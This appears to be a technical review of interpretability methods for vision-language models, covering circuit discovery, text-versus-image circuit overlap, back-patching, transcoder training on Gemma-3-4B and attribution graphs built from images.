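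Across 14 combinations of text model and task, the plain method's average error on the five most important components was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, it underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked that head 27th, while real patching ranked it 7th. Integrated gradients reduced the error from 18.1 to 3.3 per cent on GPT-2's two-names task, but only from 68.7 to 63.9 per cent on factual recall in Pythia-410M, another text model. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients separately for each head, which takes far more computation than the all-at-once version of Hanna and colleagues.

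These experiments changed one word or name at a time. Swapping an image can change every image token, and the error term grows with the square of the change in activation, so the estimates could well be worse for images. It therefore makes sense to use the estimates to shortlist parts of the model, then actually patch those parts.

### Faithfulness

The scores give a ranking, and researchers still have to decide how many components to keep. They do this by running the model on the original input while switching everything outside the circuit to its counterfactual values. If the circuit contains what the task needs, the model should still prefer the right answer. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference remains:

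$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}}$ is the logit difference of the untouched model, $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{ablated}}$ is that of the model with every component set to its counterfactual value, and $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}}$ is that of the model with only the components outside the circuit set to their counterfactual values. Suppose these are 4, −1 and 3. Faithfulness is then (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, because the circuit recovers 4 of the 5 points between the fully ablated model and the full model. The ablated value is negative because counterfactual activations favour the other answer.

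The faithfulness score can exceed 1. If the circuit in this example had a logit difference of 5, its faithfulness would be 1.2, because the omitted components on balance reduce the full model's logit difference. Hanna and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness from completeness, since a circuit can reproduce the model's performance and still lack important components, including ones that inhibit the right answer.

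### The same tasks in pictures and in words

Nikankin and colleagues used these tools to ask why vision-language models often do better on a text than on an equivalent picture. They built five tasks, each in both forms:

- In counting, the model sees seven objects or reads a list of them, and says how many are of a given kind.
- In arithmetic, it solves a sum such as 56 + 14, which it either reads as text or sees printed on a white background.
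- In the colour task, it gives the colour of, for instance, the third object from the left in a scene of four.
- In factual recall, it names an athlete's sport, a musician's instrument or a landmark's country, from a name or a photograph.
- In sentiment analysis, it decides whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

The image set excludes photographs with obvious clues, such as a basketball player holding a ball. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for text and then for pictures.

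| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by position | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

Text wins in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The exceptions are Pixtral's counting and colour tasks.

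For each model, task and format, Nikankin and colleagues scored the components on three quarters of the prompts and measured faithfulness on the rest. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of top-scoring components with a faithfulness above 80 per cent. They drew the counterfactual prompts at random from the same task, so in the counting task a prompt and its counterfactual could differ in the object named as well as in the picture. Some components in the circuit may therefore process the question rather than the image.

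The individual circuit sizes in the paper's appendix average about 5 per cent of all components for text and 13 per cent for pictures, slightly below the reported 7 and 15 per cent. The appendix also lists no sizes between 10 and 20 per cent, and some of the 20 per cent circuits are well above the faithfulness threshold. Pixtral's circuit for factual recall from pictures, for example, has a faithfulness of 94.6 per cent. For large circuits, the search probably used steps larger than the one percentage point described, so some circuits may be bigger than necessary.

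Even the smaller circuits are far too large for a person to examine part by part. In a model the size of Gemma-3-4B, a circuit with 15 per cent of all combinations of component and position would contain about 14 million of them. Researchers still have to work out what the top-ranked parts do, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) attempts to do for the heads involved in counting.

### Measuring overlap

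To compare two circuits, Nikankin and colleagues used intersection over union, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 components that share 40 have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. Large circuits overlap more by chance, so they also drew random circuits of the same sizes and corrected for them:

$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

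For example, if the random circuits overlap by 0.05, an overlap of 0.25 becomes about 0.21. They calculated overlap separately for heads and neurons and averaged the two, because there are so many more neurons than heads that a combined score would mostly reflect the neurons.

After this correction, the text and picture circuits overlapped by 12 per cent on average at the query positions and by 38 per cent at the answer position. At the data positions the overlap was close to zero.

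The words of a question are the same in both formats, so a head at the word "many" in one circuit has a counterpart in the other. Image patches have no counterparts, so at the data positions Nikankin and colleagues compared only which heads and neurons appeared. The correction for chance then depends on how the random circuits are spread across tokens. If they were spread evenly over hundreds of image tokens, nearly every component would appear at some token, and the chance level would be very high. Real circuits may reuse the same neurons at many tokens, and two circuits could then score near zero despite sharing some neurons.

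### Swapping parts between circuits

Two circuits can consist of different components and still do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues tested for this by swapping parts between the text and picture circuits. For example, they replaced the components at the query positions of the picture circuit for counting with those from the text circuit, then measured faithfulness on pictures again. They made the reverse swap in the text circuit and averaged the two results. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the result of inserting random components and 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuit.

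The exchange only changes which components count as the circuit and so keep their activations from the original picture prompt. Components outside the circuit still take theirs from a counterfactual picture prompt, so no activations move from a text run into a picture run.

Exchanging the components at the query positions or at the answer position had little effect on faithfulness, but exchanging those at the data positions reduced it to the level of random components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model processes the question and produces the answer in functionally equivalent ways for both formats, using partly redundant components, and that it differs between formats in how it processes the data, whether picture or text.

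The result for the data positions is less certain, again because the positions don't match between text and image. Nikankin and colleagues had to treat each transferred component as active at every data position, so they left a neuron that matters at one word in a list uncorrupted at all the image tokens. This differs from their intervention on the question tokens, where they exchanged components position by position.

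Another possible explanation for why the query parts are interchangeable is that the few components the circuits share produce most of the effect. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) gives some support for this in Qwen3-VL-8B. It ranked attention heads in different settings and compared the heads that two settings shared with those selected in only one. For heads scored at the question tokens, removing the shared ones did more damage than removing random heads from the same layers, in all three comparisons. None of the 12 sets found in only one setting had such an effect. The shared sets were mostly larger, though, so the comparison is not quite even. Repeating the exchange with the shared components ablated could test this explanation for the circuits of Nikankin and colleagues.

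Averaging the two directions may also hide how much they differ. In their text experiments, Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits shared 58 per cent of their nodes, but the category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit achieved only 0.20 on categories.

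### How low is 12 per cent?

Random circuits are a weak baseline for judging the overlap between formats. A more useful baseline would be the overlap between two circuits for the same task and format, each found from a different half of the data. If those two circuits shared only half their components, an overlap of 38 per cent between formats would look high.

In text models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the integrated-gradients method with the one from *RelP* (2025), which replaces the gradients with coefficients from an older technique for tracing a network's output back through its layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 when the units were heads and whole MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were neurons. So a low overlap score can reflect uncertainty in the search as much as a difference in mechanism.

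A high overlap score can also mislead. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks when the units were heads and whole MLP blocks, even though some of the tasks were unrelated, such as addition and science questions. Most of the shared parts were MLP blocks, which the model probably needs for almost everything. When the units were neurons, circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, but neither did circuits for different examples of the same task. In the median case, only about 4 per cent of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. Nikankin and colleagues average scores over prompts before choosing components, which should make their circuits more consistent, but most of their components are also single neurons.

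Unit size also affects the results in vision-language models. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) scored whole attention and MLP sublayers on factual recall. In Gemma-3-12B, the early layers mattered at the tokens of the name or picture, and the middle-to-late layers mattered at the last token, whether the model received a name or a photograph. Nikankin and colleagues studied the same model and found little overlap between the components used for images and those used for text. Both results can be right, since different neurons in the same layers would produce this pattern.

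The number of components kept matters just as much, because it can change whether two sets of heads look mostly different or nearly the same. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* compared rankings of heads from two collections of prompts. The rankings had the same top head, but they shared only a third of their heads when the paper kept the top 3 to 8. From about 40 heads upwards, they shared 80 to 85 per cent.

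Unequal circuit sizes also limit the maximum score. If a text circuit has 7 per cent of the components, a picture circuit has 15 per cent, and every text component is also in the picture circuit, intersection over union is 7/15, or 0.47, which becomes 0.44 after correction for chance. If the sizes at the answer position differ by the same factor, an overlap of 38 per cent would mean that about nine tenths of the text components there are also in the picture circuit. Nikankin and colleagues give sizes only for whole circuits, so the maximum score at that position is unknown. Their figures support the claim that the two circuits are not identical, but their description of the circuits as "largely disjoint" is harder to justify at the answer position.

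### Back-patching

Nikankin and colleagues looked at activations at the data positions because the formats seemed to differ there. For each image token, they used cosine similarity to find the most similar token in the equivalent text at the same layer, then averaged the similarities over the image. By this measure, the image tokens mostly came to resemble text in layers too late to affect the tokens that follow.

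They then tried to make the late, more text-like versions available sooner. This technique, called back-patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the picture and question, and save the activations of all the image tokens at a late layer.
2. Run the same input again, and write the saved activations over those of the image tokens at an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, so that the question tokens can read the late versions.

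Nikankin and colleagues moved one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time. With the best layers for each model and task, accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 points across the 15 combinations, or about 32 per cent of the gap between pictures and text. The gains were very uneven. Pixtral's accuracy on sentiment rose by 17.8 points, and without that result the average would be about 3.7 points.

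Back-patching sends image tokens through some layers twice, which gives them extra computation. To check whether the extra computation alone explains the improvement, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions of the tasks. The gain was smaller for text in about 79 per cent of cases, which they take as evidence that the improvement comes from the resemblance to text. But accuracy on text was often so high that it could hardly improve. Qwen solved 99.2 per cent of the written sums without back-patching, so its largest possible gain was 0.8 points, compared with 32.4 for the picture versions.

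Repeating the procedure is a better test of the extra-computation explanation. Nikankin and colleagues sent the image tokens through the same layers up to ten times, and accuracy fell after the first repetition in all but one combination of model and task. More computation is therefore not enough by itself. They suggest that accuracy falls because the activations drift away from anything the model encountered in training.

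The improvement is probably somewhat inflated, because they picked the best layers for each model and task and mention no separate set of prompts for testing that choice. They describe taking source layers from the upper half of the decoder and destination layers from the lower half, but they must have searched more widely, because Qwen's best source for arithmetic is layer 11 and its best destination for counting is layer 15. With many settings to choose from and only 383 counting pictures for Qwen, some would look good by luck.

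Results on VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, are more reassuring because they cover 3,000 questions per model, which leaves luck in choosing the layers with less influence. Accuracy rose from 65.0 to 68.2 per cent for Qwen, from 62.2 to 66.2 for Pixtral and from 65.7 to 70.3 for Gemma. Here too, the paper mentions no separate test set.

Venhoff and colleagues tried back-patching on factual recall in three LLaVA models, using questions that each model had answered wrongly from a picture but its original language model had answered correctly from the name. Back-patching corrected 13 per cent of the answers. Copying in MLP outputs that the original language model computed from the name corrected 35 per cent at chosen positions and 16 per cent at random ones. Venhoff and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and moved 11 at a time, which gave back-patching less chance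 to succeed. But Nikankin and colleagues also gained little from it on factual recall, between 0.3 and 2.4 points, and suggest that identifying a person or landmark may need more processing at the question tokens.

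## Training transcoders on image and text tokens

Ranking heads and neurons leaves researchers with too many parts to examine, and many of the neurons respond to several unrelated things. Yang and colleagues instead trace features, which they find by training a transcoder for each of Gemma-3-4B's 34 MLP blocks. A transcoder approximates its block with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at each token.

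### Why imitate the block?

Transcoders developed from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild an activation $x$ from a few features:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores how strongly $x$ matches one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction one feature adds to the output. The terms $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constants. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

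A transcoder has the same form, but its input is the vector $u$ that enters an MLP block, and its output $\text{TC}(u)$ should match the block's output $m(u)$. Training therefore reduces $\lVert m(u) - \text{TC}(u) \rVert^2$.

The difference matters when a path runs through an MLP block. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a and b are the activations of a "red" and a "round" feature before the block. If one activation is 1 and the other is 0, the neuron outputs 0, and if both are 1, it outputs 1. The effect of "red" therefore depends on "round". A real block has thousands of such neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that SAE features usually combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Circuits built from SAE features either become too large to handle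 or mix up what is true of one input with what is true in general.

With transcoders, one feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later layer at the same position is a simple product:

$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_s$ is its decoder direction and $e_t$ is the encoder row of the later feature. If $a_s$ is 3 and the dot product of $d_s$ and $e_t$ is 0.4, the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the later one's score. Only $a_s$ changes from one input to another. The calculation works as long as the researcher holds the model's rescaling steps at their values for that input. For paths between positions, the researcher must also hold the attention weights fixed, because a transcoder does not explain how attention moves information from the picture to the words.

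### Measuring sparsity and error

Dunefsky and colleagues kept activations sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the activations. The two recipes for Gemma-3-4B compared below instead use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero.

For example, take a transcoder with four features and $k = 2$. At one token the encoder's scores are 3, 1, 0.5 and −2. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, and TopK removes the 0.5. If the first three features have decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the output is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) = (3, 2). If the MLP block's real output is (3.5, 2.5), the error is (0.5, 0.5), which is what the third feature would have added.

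The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the spread of the real outputs $y_i$ around their mean $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

The squared error in the example is 0.5. If the average over all tokens is also 0.5, and the average squared distance of the real outputs from their mean is 10, the FVU is 0.05. A transcoder that always output the mean would have an FVU of 1.

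A feature is dead if it almost never activates. Yang and colleagues count a feature as dead when it stays below a minimal threshold for a long stretch of training, and as live again if it recovers. TopK can keep features dead because a feature outside the top $k$ has no effect on the output, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error.

### Two recipes for Gemma-3-4B

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues published their own transcoders for the same model, three months after Yang and colleagues published theirs. The table compares the two training recipes.

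| | Yang and colleagues | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text data | 144,000 SmolLM passages of 2,048 tokens | 200M tokens of Natural Instructions |
| Image data | 144,000 ImageNet pictures with captions; 72,000 Cauldron pictures with questions | 300M tokens from COCO, VQAv2 and CLEVR, after the text |
| Features per layer | 163,840 (also half and twice as many) | 40,960 |
| Active features per token | 48 | 64 |
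| Training time | About 60 hours on 8 H100 GPUs | About 7 hours per layer on one A100 |
| Average FVU | Plotted by layer, no average | 0.049 |

Yang and colleagues say that each MLP layer's dictionary has 64 × 2,560 × 34, or 5.6 million, features. This must be the total for all 34 layers, because 5.6 million features in one layer would need 28.5 billion weights in that layer alone. Even with 163,840 features per layer, the full set of transcoders has 28.5 billion weights, about nine times as many as the decoder it is meant to explain. The smaller dictionaries of Damianos and colleagues have 7.1 billion weights in total.

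Training took about 480 H100 hours in one case and 240 A100 hours in the other. An H100 is faster than an A100, so the first case used more than twice as much compute.

### Choosing the pictures

Yang and colleagues used 295 million text tokens and 55 million image tokens from 216,000 pictures, so image tokens make up about 16 per cent of the data, leaving out captions and questions. For Damianos and colleagues, the share is probably around half, because each second-phase example has 256 image tokens and usually only a few dozen words.

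The number of different images is a better guide to how much visual material a transcoder gets than the token count, which overstates it. Yang and colleagues remark that all 256 tokens of a simple image may be no more useful for interpreting a feature than a single text token. VQAv2 also pairs each image with several questions, and its images come from COCO, which is already in the mixture. Repeating an image gives the transcoder no new image activations, because a question that comes after the image cannot change Gemma 3's activations for it.

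The content of the training data also matters. ImageNet photographs mostly show one main object, and CLEVR consists of computer-generated scenes of simple 3D shapes, so neither is much use for learning features for charts or written sums. Yang and colleagues sampled evenly from Cauldron's 50 subsets, which cover a wider range of visual questions. Damianos and colleagues acknowledge that their 500 million tokens may not cover rarer or more specialised links between images and text.

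### Dead features in the early layers

Yang and colleagues found far more dead features in their transcoders for early layers, such as layer 3, than in those for middle layers, such as layer 15. They suggest that the early layers may hold condensed information from the image encoder or need a much larger dictionary. The second explanation is odd, since a layer that leaves many features unused does not obviously need more. The training method could also be responsible. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes two standard ways to make TopK dictionaries use more of their features: initialising the decoder as the transpose of the encoder, and adding an auxiliary loss that gives otherwise unused features something to reconstruct. Yang and colleagues say they minimised only the reconstruction error, so they apparently left out the auxiliary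 loss.

Damianos and colleagues trained smaller dictionaries, and all 40,960 features fired at least once across 10,000 examples from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. Firing once is an easier test than staying active during training, and they do not give counts by layer, so the early layers could still be worse than the rest.

Dead features harm circuit tracing most in the early layers, because image tokens enter the decoder there. Yang and colleagues believe these layers represent colours and simple patterns but say they have no mature method for extracting these features. A graph may therefore be hardest to read at the start of the visual computation.

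They also found that layer 11 had an unusual training curve and features that were harder to interpret. They attribute this to the layer's global attention, but they do not report the same problem in the other four global layers. Global attention also makes a difference only in the 2,048-token text passages, not with one picture and a short caption, so the cause remains unclear.

### How many active features?

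Damianos and colleagues compared several sparsity settings and found an average FVU of 0.051 with 32 active features, 0.049 with 64 or 128, and 0.054 with 256. A transcoder allowed 256 active features should in principle be able to match one allowed 128, so the increase at 256 probably comes from training. The L1 version had a higher FVU, 0.078, but the comparison with TopK is incomplete without the number of features it used.

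They also trained an SAE with 64 active features on the MLP outputs, and its FVU was 0.048. Predicting the block's output from its input was therefore almost as accurate as rebuilding the output directly. In their patch-removal examples, the transcoders also picked out image regions that mattered more to the answer.

The choice of $k$ affects the size of the graph. With 270 tokens and 34 layers, $k = 48$ allows up to 440,640 active features before pruning, and $k = 64$ allows 587,520. About 95 per cent of these features are at image tokens. The small improvement in FVU from raising $k$ from 32 to 64 may therefore not be worth twice as many nodes.

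TopK also allows a patch of empty sky as many active features as a patch containing a face. JumpReLU instead gives each feature its own threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used JumpReLU for its SAEs and transcoders. Yang and colleagues did not compare TopK and JumpReLU, and they suggest that others should.

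Sparse dictionaries can also contain features that fire on almost every input and therefore carry little information about any particular one. Damianos and colleagues found 45 features that fired for all 2,413 distinct text tokens in their sample. These features cannot all have fired at every occurrence, because common tokens activated only 35.4 features on average. McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent features during training, which removed every SAE feature that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

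Damianos and colleagues conclude from the same analysis that their features do not have single meanings, since only 4 of the 40,960 fired for just one distinct token. That test is too strict, because a clear "planet" feature would fail it by firing for "Mars", "Venus" and "Saturn".

### Duplicate features and cross-layer transcoders

Training each layer's transcoder separately can produce near-duplicates like those Yang and colleagues found among image features. If the MLP blocks of five layers each strengthen a "Mars" direction a little, each of the five transcoders needs its own feature for it.

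Duplicate features can make a circuit seem weaker than it is. If the five "Mars" features each contribute 0.2 to the logit difference, and a researcher removes every feature that contributes less than 0.25, their combined contribution of 1.0 disappears from the graph. Switching off one of the five to test its importance is also misleading, because the other four still provide most of the effect.

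A cross-layer transcoder addresses this by letting a feature write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give the output at layer $\ell'$ as

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\, z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

where $z_\ell$ holds the feature activations found at layer $\ell$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. One "Mars" feature can then replace all five. On a text prompt given to Gemma-3-1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a graph from a cross-layer transcoder needed fewer features than one from separate transcoders to account for the same share of the total influence.

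Duplication can also occur within a layer, when a large dictionary splits one general feature into several narrower versions. Even a single feature appears as dozens of nodes if it fires at dozens of similar patches, because a node is a feature at one position. A cross-layer design solves neither problem. Researchers can identify the kind of duplication by comparing decoder directions within a layer and matching features between layers. McDougall and colleagues matched features between layers by taking the dot product of an earlier feature's decoder direction and a later feature's encoder row.

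The main drawback of cross-layer transcoders is their size. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it would need 595 decoder matrices instead of 34. With 40,960 features per layer, it would have about 66 billion weights, compared with 7.1 billion for separate transcoders. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

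CLT-Forge, an open-source library, makes such training practical for academic groups, at least on small models. Draye and colleagues used it to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a text model with 16 layers. The transcoder had 65,536 features per layer, and training it on 300 million text tokens took 17 hours on one machine with 8 H100s. The library divides the features among the GPUs and can save the model's activations to disk to avoid recomputing them. Compression reduced these files from about 20 terabytes to 4, although storing the numbers as 8-bit integers introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5 per cent. The transcoders explained about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance.

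A cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-3-4B would have 66 billion weights, about three times as many as in the Llama run. Common training setups need around 16 bytes of memory per weight, which comes to over a terabyte, while eight 80-gigabyte H100s have 640 gigabytes. Each token would also take about 2.7 times as much disk space as in the Llama run. A cross-layer transcoder could still be trained for a vision-language model's decoder, but it would probably require several machines or a smaller dictionary. Draye and colleagues tested the library only on text models, though other researchers have trained cross-layer transcoders for image encoders.

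### Does training on images lower the error?

Yang and colleagues also trained transcoders on their text data alone. The multimodal transcoders had a lower FVU in every layer, with the largest gap in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that visual features add constraints that make the model's representations easier to explain. But they acknowledge that they measured each version on its own kind of data. The comparison therefore does not show that a multimodal transcoder explains any given token better.

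Image tokens may be easier to reconstruct, since many patches of a picture look alike. FVU can also fall without any improvement in reconstruction. Suppose text tokens have an average squared error of 1 and a variance of 10, for an FVU of 0.10. Suppose also that an equal number of image tokens have the same error and variance but a different mean. If the squared distance between the means is 40, the combined data has a variance of 10 + 40/4 = 20, and the FVU drops to 0.05.

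A fair comparison would run both versions on the same held-out data and report the error separately for text tokens and image tokens. If the multimodal transcoders had a lower error on image tokens and about the same error on text tokens, the case for training on images would be strong. Yang and colleagues do not report these errors. Damianos and colleagues do not say what data their 0.049 was measured on, or whether their transcoders do better or worse on image tokens than on text tokens.

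Another experiment produced the opposite order. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 50,000 pairs of pictures and questions, using all positions, only the image positions or only the text positions. The text-position SAEs had the lowest FVU. The SAEs started from dictionaries trained on text, which probably favoured the text positions, so this result does not refute Yang and colleagues. But it shows that adding image tokens to the data need not lower the FVU.

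Researchers can also replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and check its answers. *Line of Sight* (2025) did this with SAEs for a vision-language model. Accuracy on visual questions dropped only slightly when activations were replaced at the image tokens, but fell almost to chance when they were replaced at all tokens. The small drop may not mean that the image-token reconstructions are accurate, because even poor ones would do little harm if the image information had already moved to the text positions.

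### Are the public transcoders for Gemma 3 suitable?

Pretrained transcoders already exist for Gemma 3. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 at all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the 4B model, researchers can choose dictionaries with about 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer. Many of the transcoders also have a skip connection, a matrix that maps the block's input straight to its output. It handles the linear part of the block's computation, so the features only have to account for the rest.

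However, McDougall and colleagues trained all of these on text. They used the same kind of text as in Gemma 3's pre-training, then fine-tuned versions for the chat models on user prompts and the models' replies. The evaluations also used text, so they do not show how well the transcoders work on image tokens.

Tests of the previous generation, Gemma Scope, give some reason for caution. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected an image encoder to Gemma-2-2B, trained only the linear layer between them, and applied Gemma Scope's text-trained SAEs to the image tokens. Reconstruction error was high in the early layers and settled only around layer 18 of 26. They did not divide the error by the variance, so part of the difference between layers could reflect the size of the activations. But the number of active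 features and the rate at which feature descriptions matched the picture settled at about the same depth, which makes a real change in the image representations more likely.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same delay in a Gemma 2 model, but in a LLaMA model the error at image tokens remained high in every layer. Gemma 3 may behave differently because Google trained its decoder on images as well as text, and a transcoder might transfer better or worse than an SAE. Researchers should therefore measure Gemma Scope 2's error at the image tokens in each layer before using it on an image. If the error is too high, they could continue training the transcoders on image data, much as Batra and colleagues did with text-trained SAEs.

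## Building an attribution graph from an image and a prompt

Once every MLP block has a transcoder, researchers can build an attribution graph for one image, one prompt and one next token at a time. Most of the steps come from *Circuit Tracing*, but Yang and colleagues made a few changes for images.

### Correcting the replacement model

The first step is to replace each MLP block with its transcoder. The resulting replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, because each layer's inputs already contain the errors of earlier layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer text model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original model completed them correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

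Researchers therefore correct the replacement model for the input under study. They run the original model once and save the transcoder's error at every layer and position:

$$\varepsilon = m(u) - \text{TC}(u)$$

Adding $\varepsilon$ back to the transcoder's output keeps every later activation and the answer the same as in the original run. The researchers also hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run.

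The corrected model is built to match the original on this input, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Freezing the attention weights also means the graph shows what a head carried from a patch but not why the head attended to it.

### Virtual weights

With its attention weights fixed, a head only multiplies vectors by constants and adds them up. Doubling a feature's activation therefore doubles its direct contribution to any later feature. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

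$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, e_t$$

As before, $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder direction and $e_t$ the target's encoder row. The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ describes how a change at the source's position reaches the target's position through attention heads and the residual stream, without passing through an MLP block. The number $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, which is not one of the model's parameters, although the two features interact as if it were.

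Suppose two heads carry a feature from an image patch to a word. The first gives the patch an attention weight of 0.5, and the vector it would write at full attention has a dot product of 1.0 with the target feature's encoder row. For the second head, these values are 0.2 and 0.5. The virtual weight is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

A researcher can't determine the links between the picture and the words from the model's parameters alone, because these virtual weights include the attention weights, which change with the input.

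In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the public library that Yang and colleagues extended. The library fills in the graph by running one backward pass from each target, blocking gradients at the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation divisors. Each pass gives the direct effect of every earlier node on the target, so researchers do not need a separate calculation for each pair of features. These effects are exact for the corrected model, unlike the estimates from attribution patching.

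### A worked example

Suppose the target is a "planet" feature at the last word of the prompt, only three nodes contribute to it, and its bias (a constant not attributed to any source) is zero.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image feature at one patch | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 52% |
| Text feature at the last word | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 26% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 | 22% |
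| Total | | | 2.3 | 100% |

The target's score is 2.3, of which 52 per cent comes from the image feature.

For real targets, the sum of the contributions usually differs from the target's score by a constant because Yang and colleagues' transcoders have bias terms, although they write that the sum is exact. Contributions can also be negative, in which case shares of the score mean little. If a fourth node contributed −1.0, the score would be 1.3, and the image feature's 1.2 would be 92 per cent of it. To measure influence, *Circuit Tracing* instead divides the absolute value of each contribution by the sum of the absolute values, which gives the image feature 1.2/3.3, or 36 per cent.

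Under the TopK rule with $k = 48$, a feature with a score of 2.3 is active only if fewer than 48 other features at that position score higher. The graph shows how the feature reached 2.3, but not why enough other features scored lower for it to be active.

### Error nodes

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows which features produced the missing part of the MLP output. In the example, 22 per cent of the target's score is therefore untraceable and could come from the image, the prompt or both.

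These losses build up along a path. If a fifth of the influence goes to error nodes at every step, 64 per cent remains traceable after two steps and 41 per cent after four. *Circuit Tracing* scores single steps and whole paths separately. The completeness score is the share of inputs to the graph's important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. On one text prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement.

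Longer paths probably explain most of that gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones. With the separate transcoders, a chain of near-identical "Copenhagen" features passed the same information from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues also used separate transcoders, in a model with almost twice as many layers. They do not report either score, so it is hard to tell how much of the influence in their graphs ends in error nodes.

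### What an image adds to the graph

In a text-only graph, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens are source nodes, which have no edges leading into them. For Gemma 3, the 256 image embeddings are also source nodes. An edge can run directly from an image embedding to a feature in a late layer, because the embedding stays in the residual stream, where an attention head can read it.

In an ordinary text graph, edges never run from a later token to an earlier one, but two-way attention lets a feature at the bottom-right patch contribute to one at the top left. Yang and colleagues changed the library to allow this. The graph still has no loops, because every edge between features leads to a later layer. The number of position pairs that can pass information within the image roughly doubles, from 32,896 to 65,536. Without the new edges, the contributions to many image features would no longer add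 up to those features' scores.

The largest practical effect of adding an image is that the graph has more nodes. According to Hanna and colleagues, the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input, which slows down the calculation and can make the table of edges too large to store. In a 270-token input with 14 text tokens, the text alone allows at most 22,848 active features, while the whole input allows up to 440,640. A table with an entry for every pair of those 440,640 features would have 194 billion entries.

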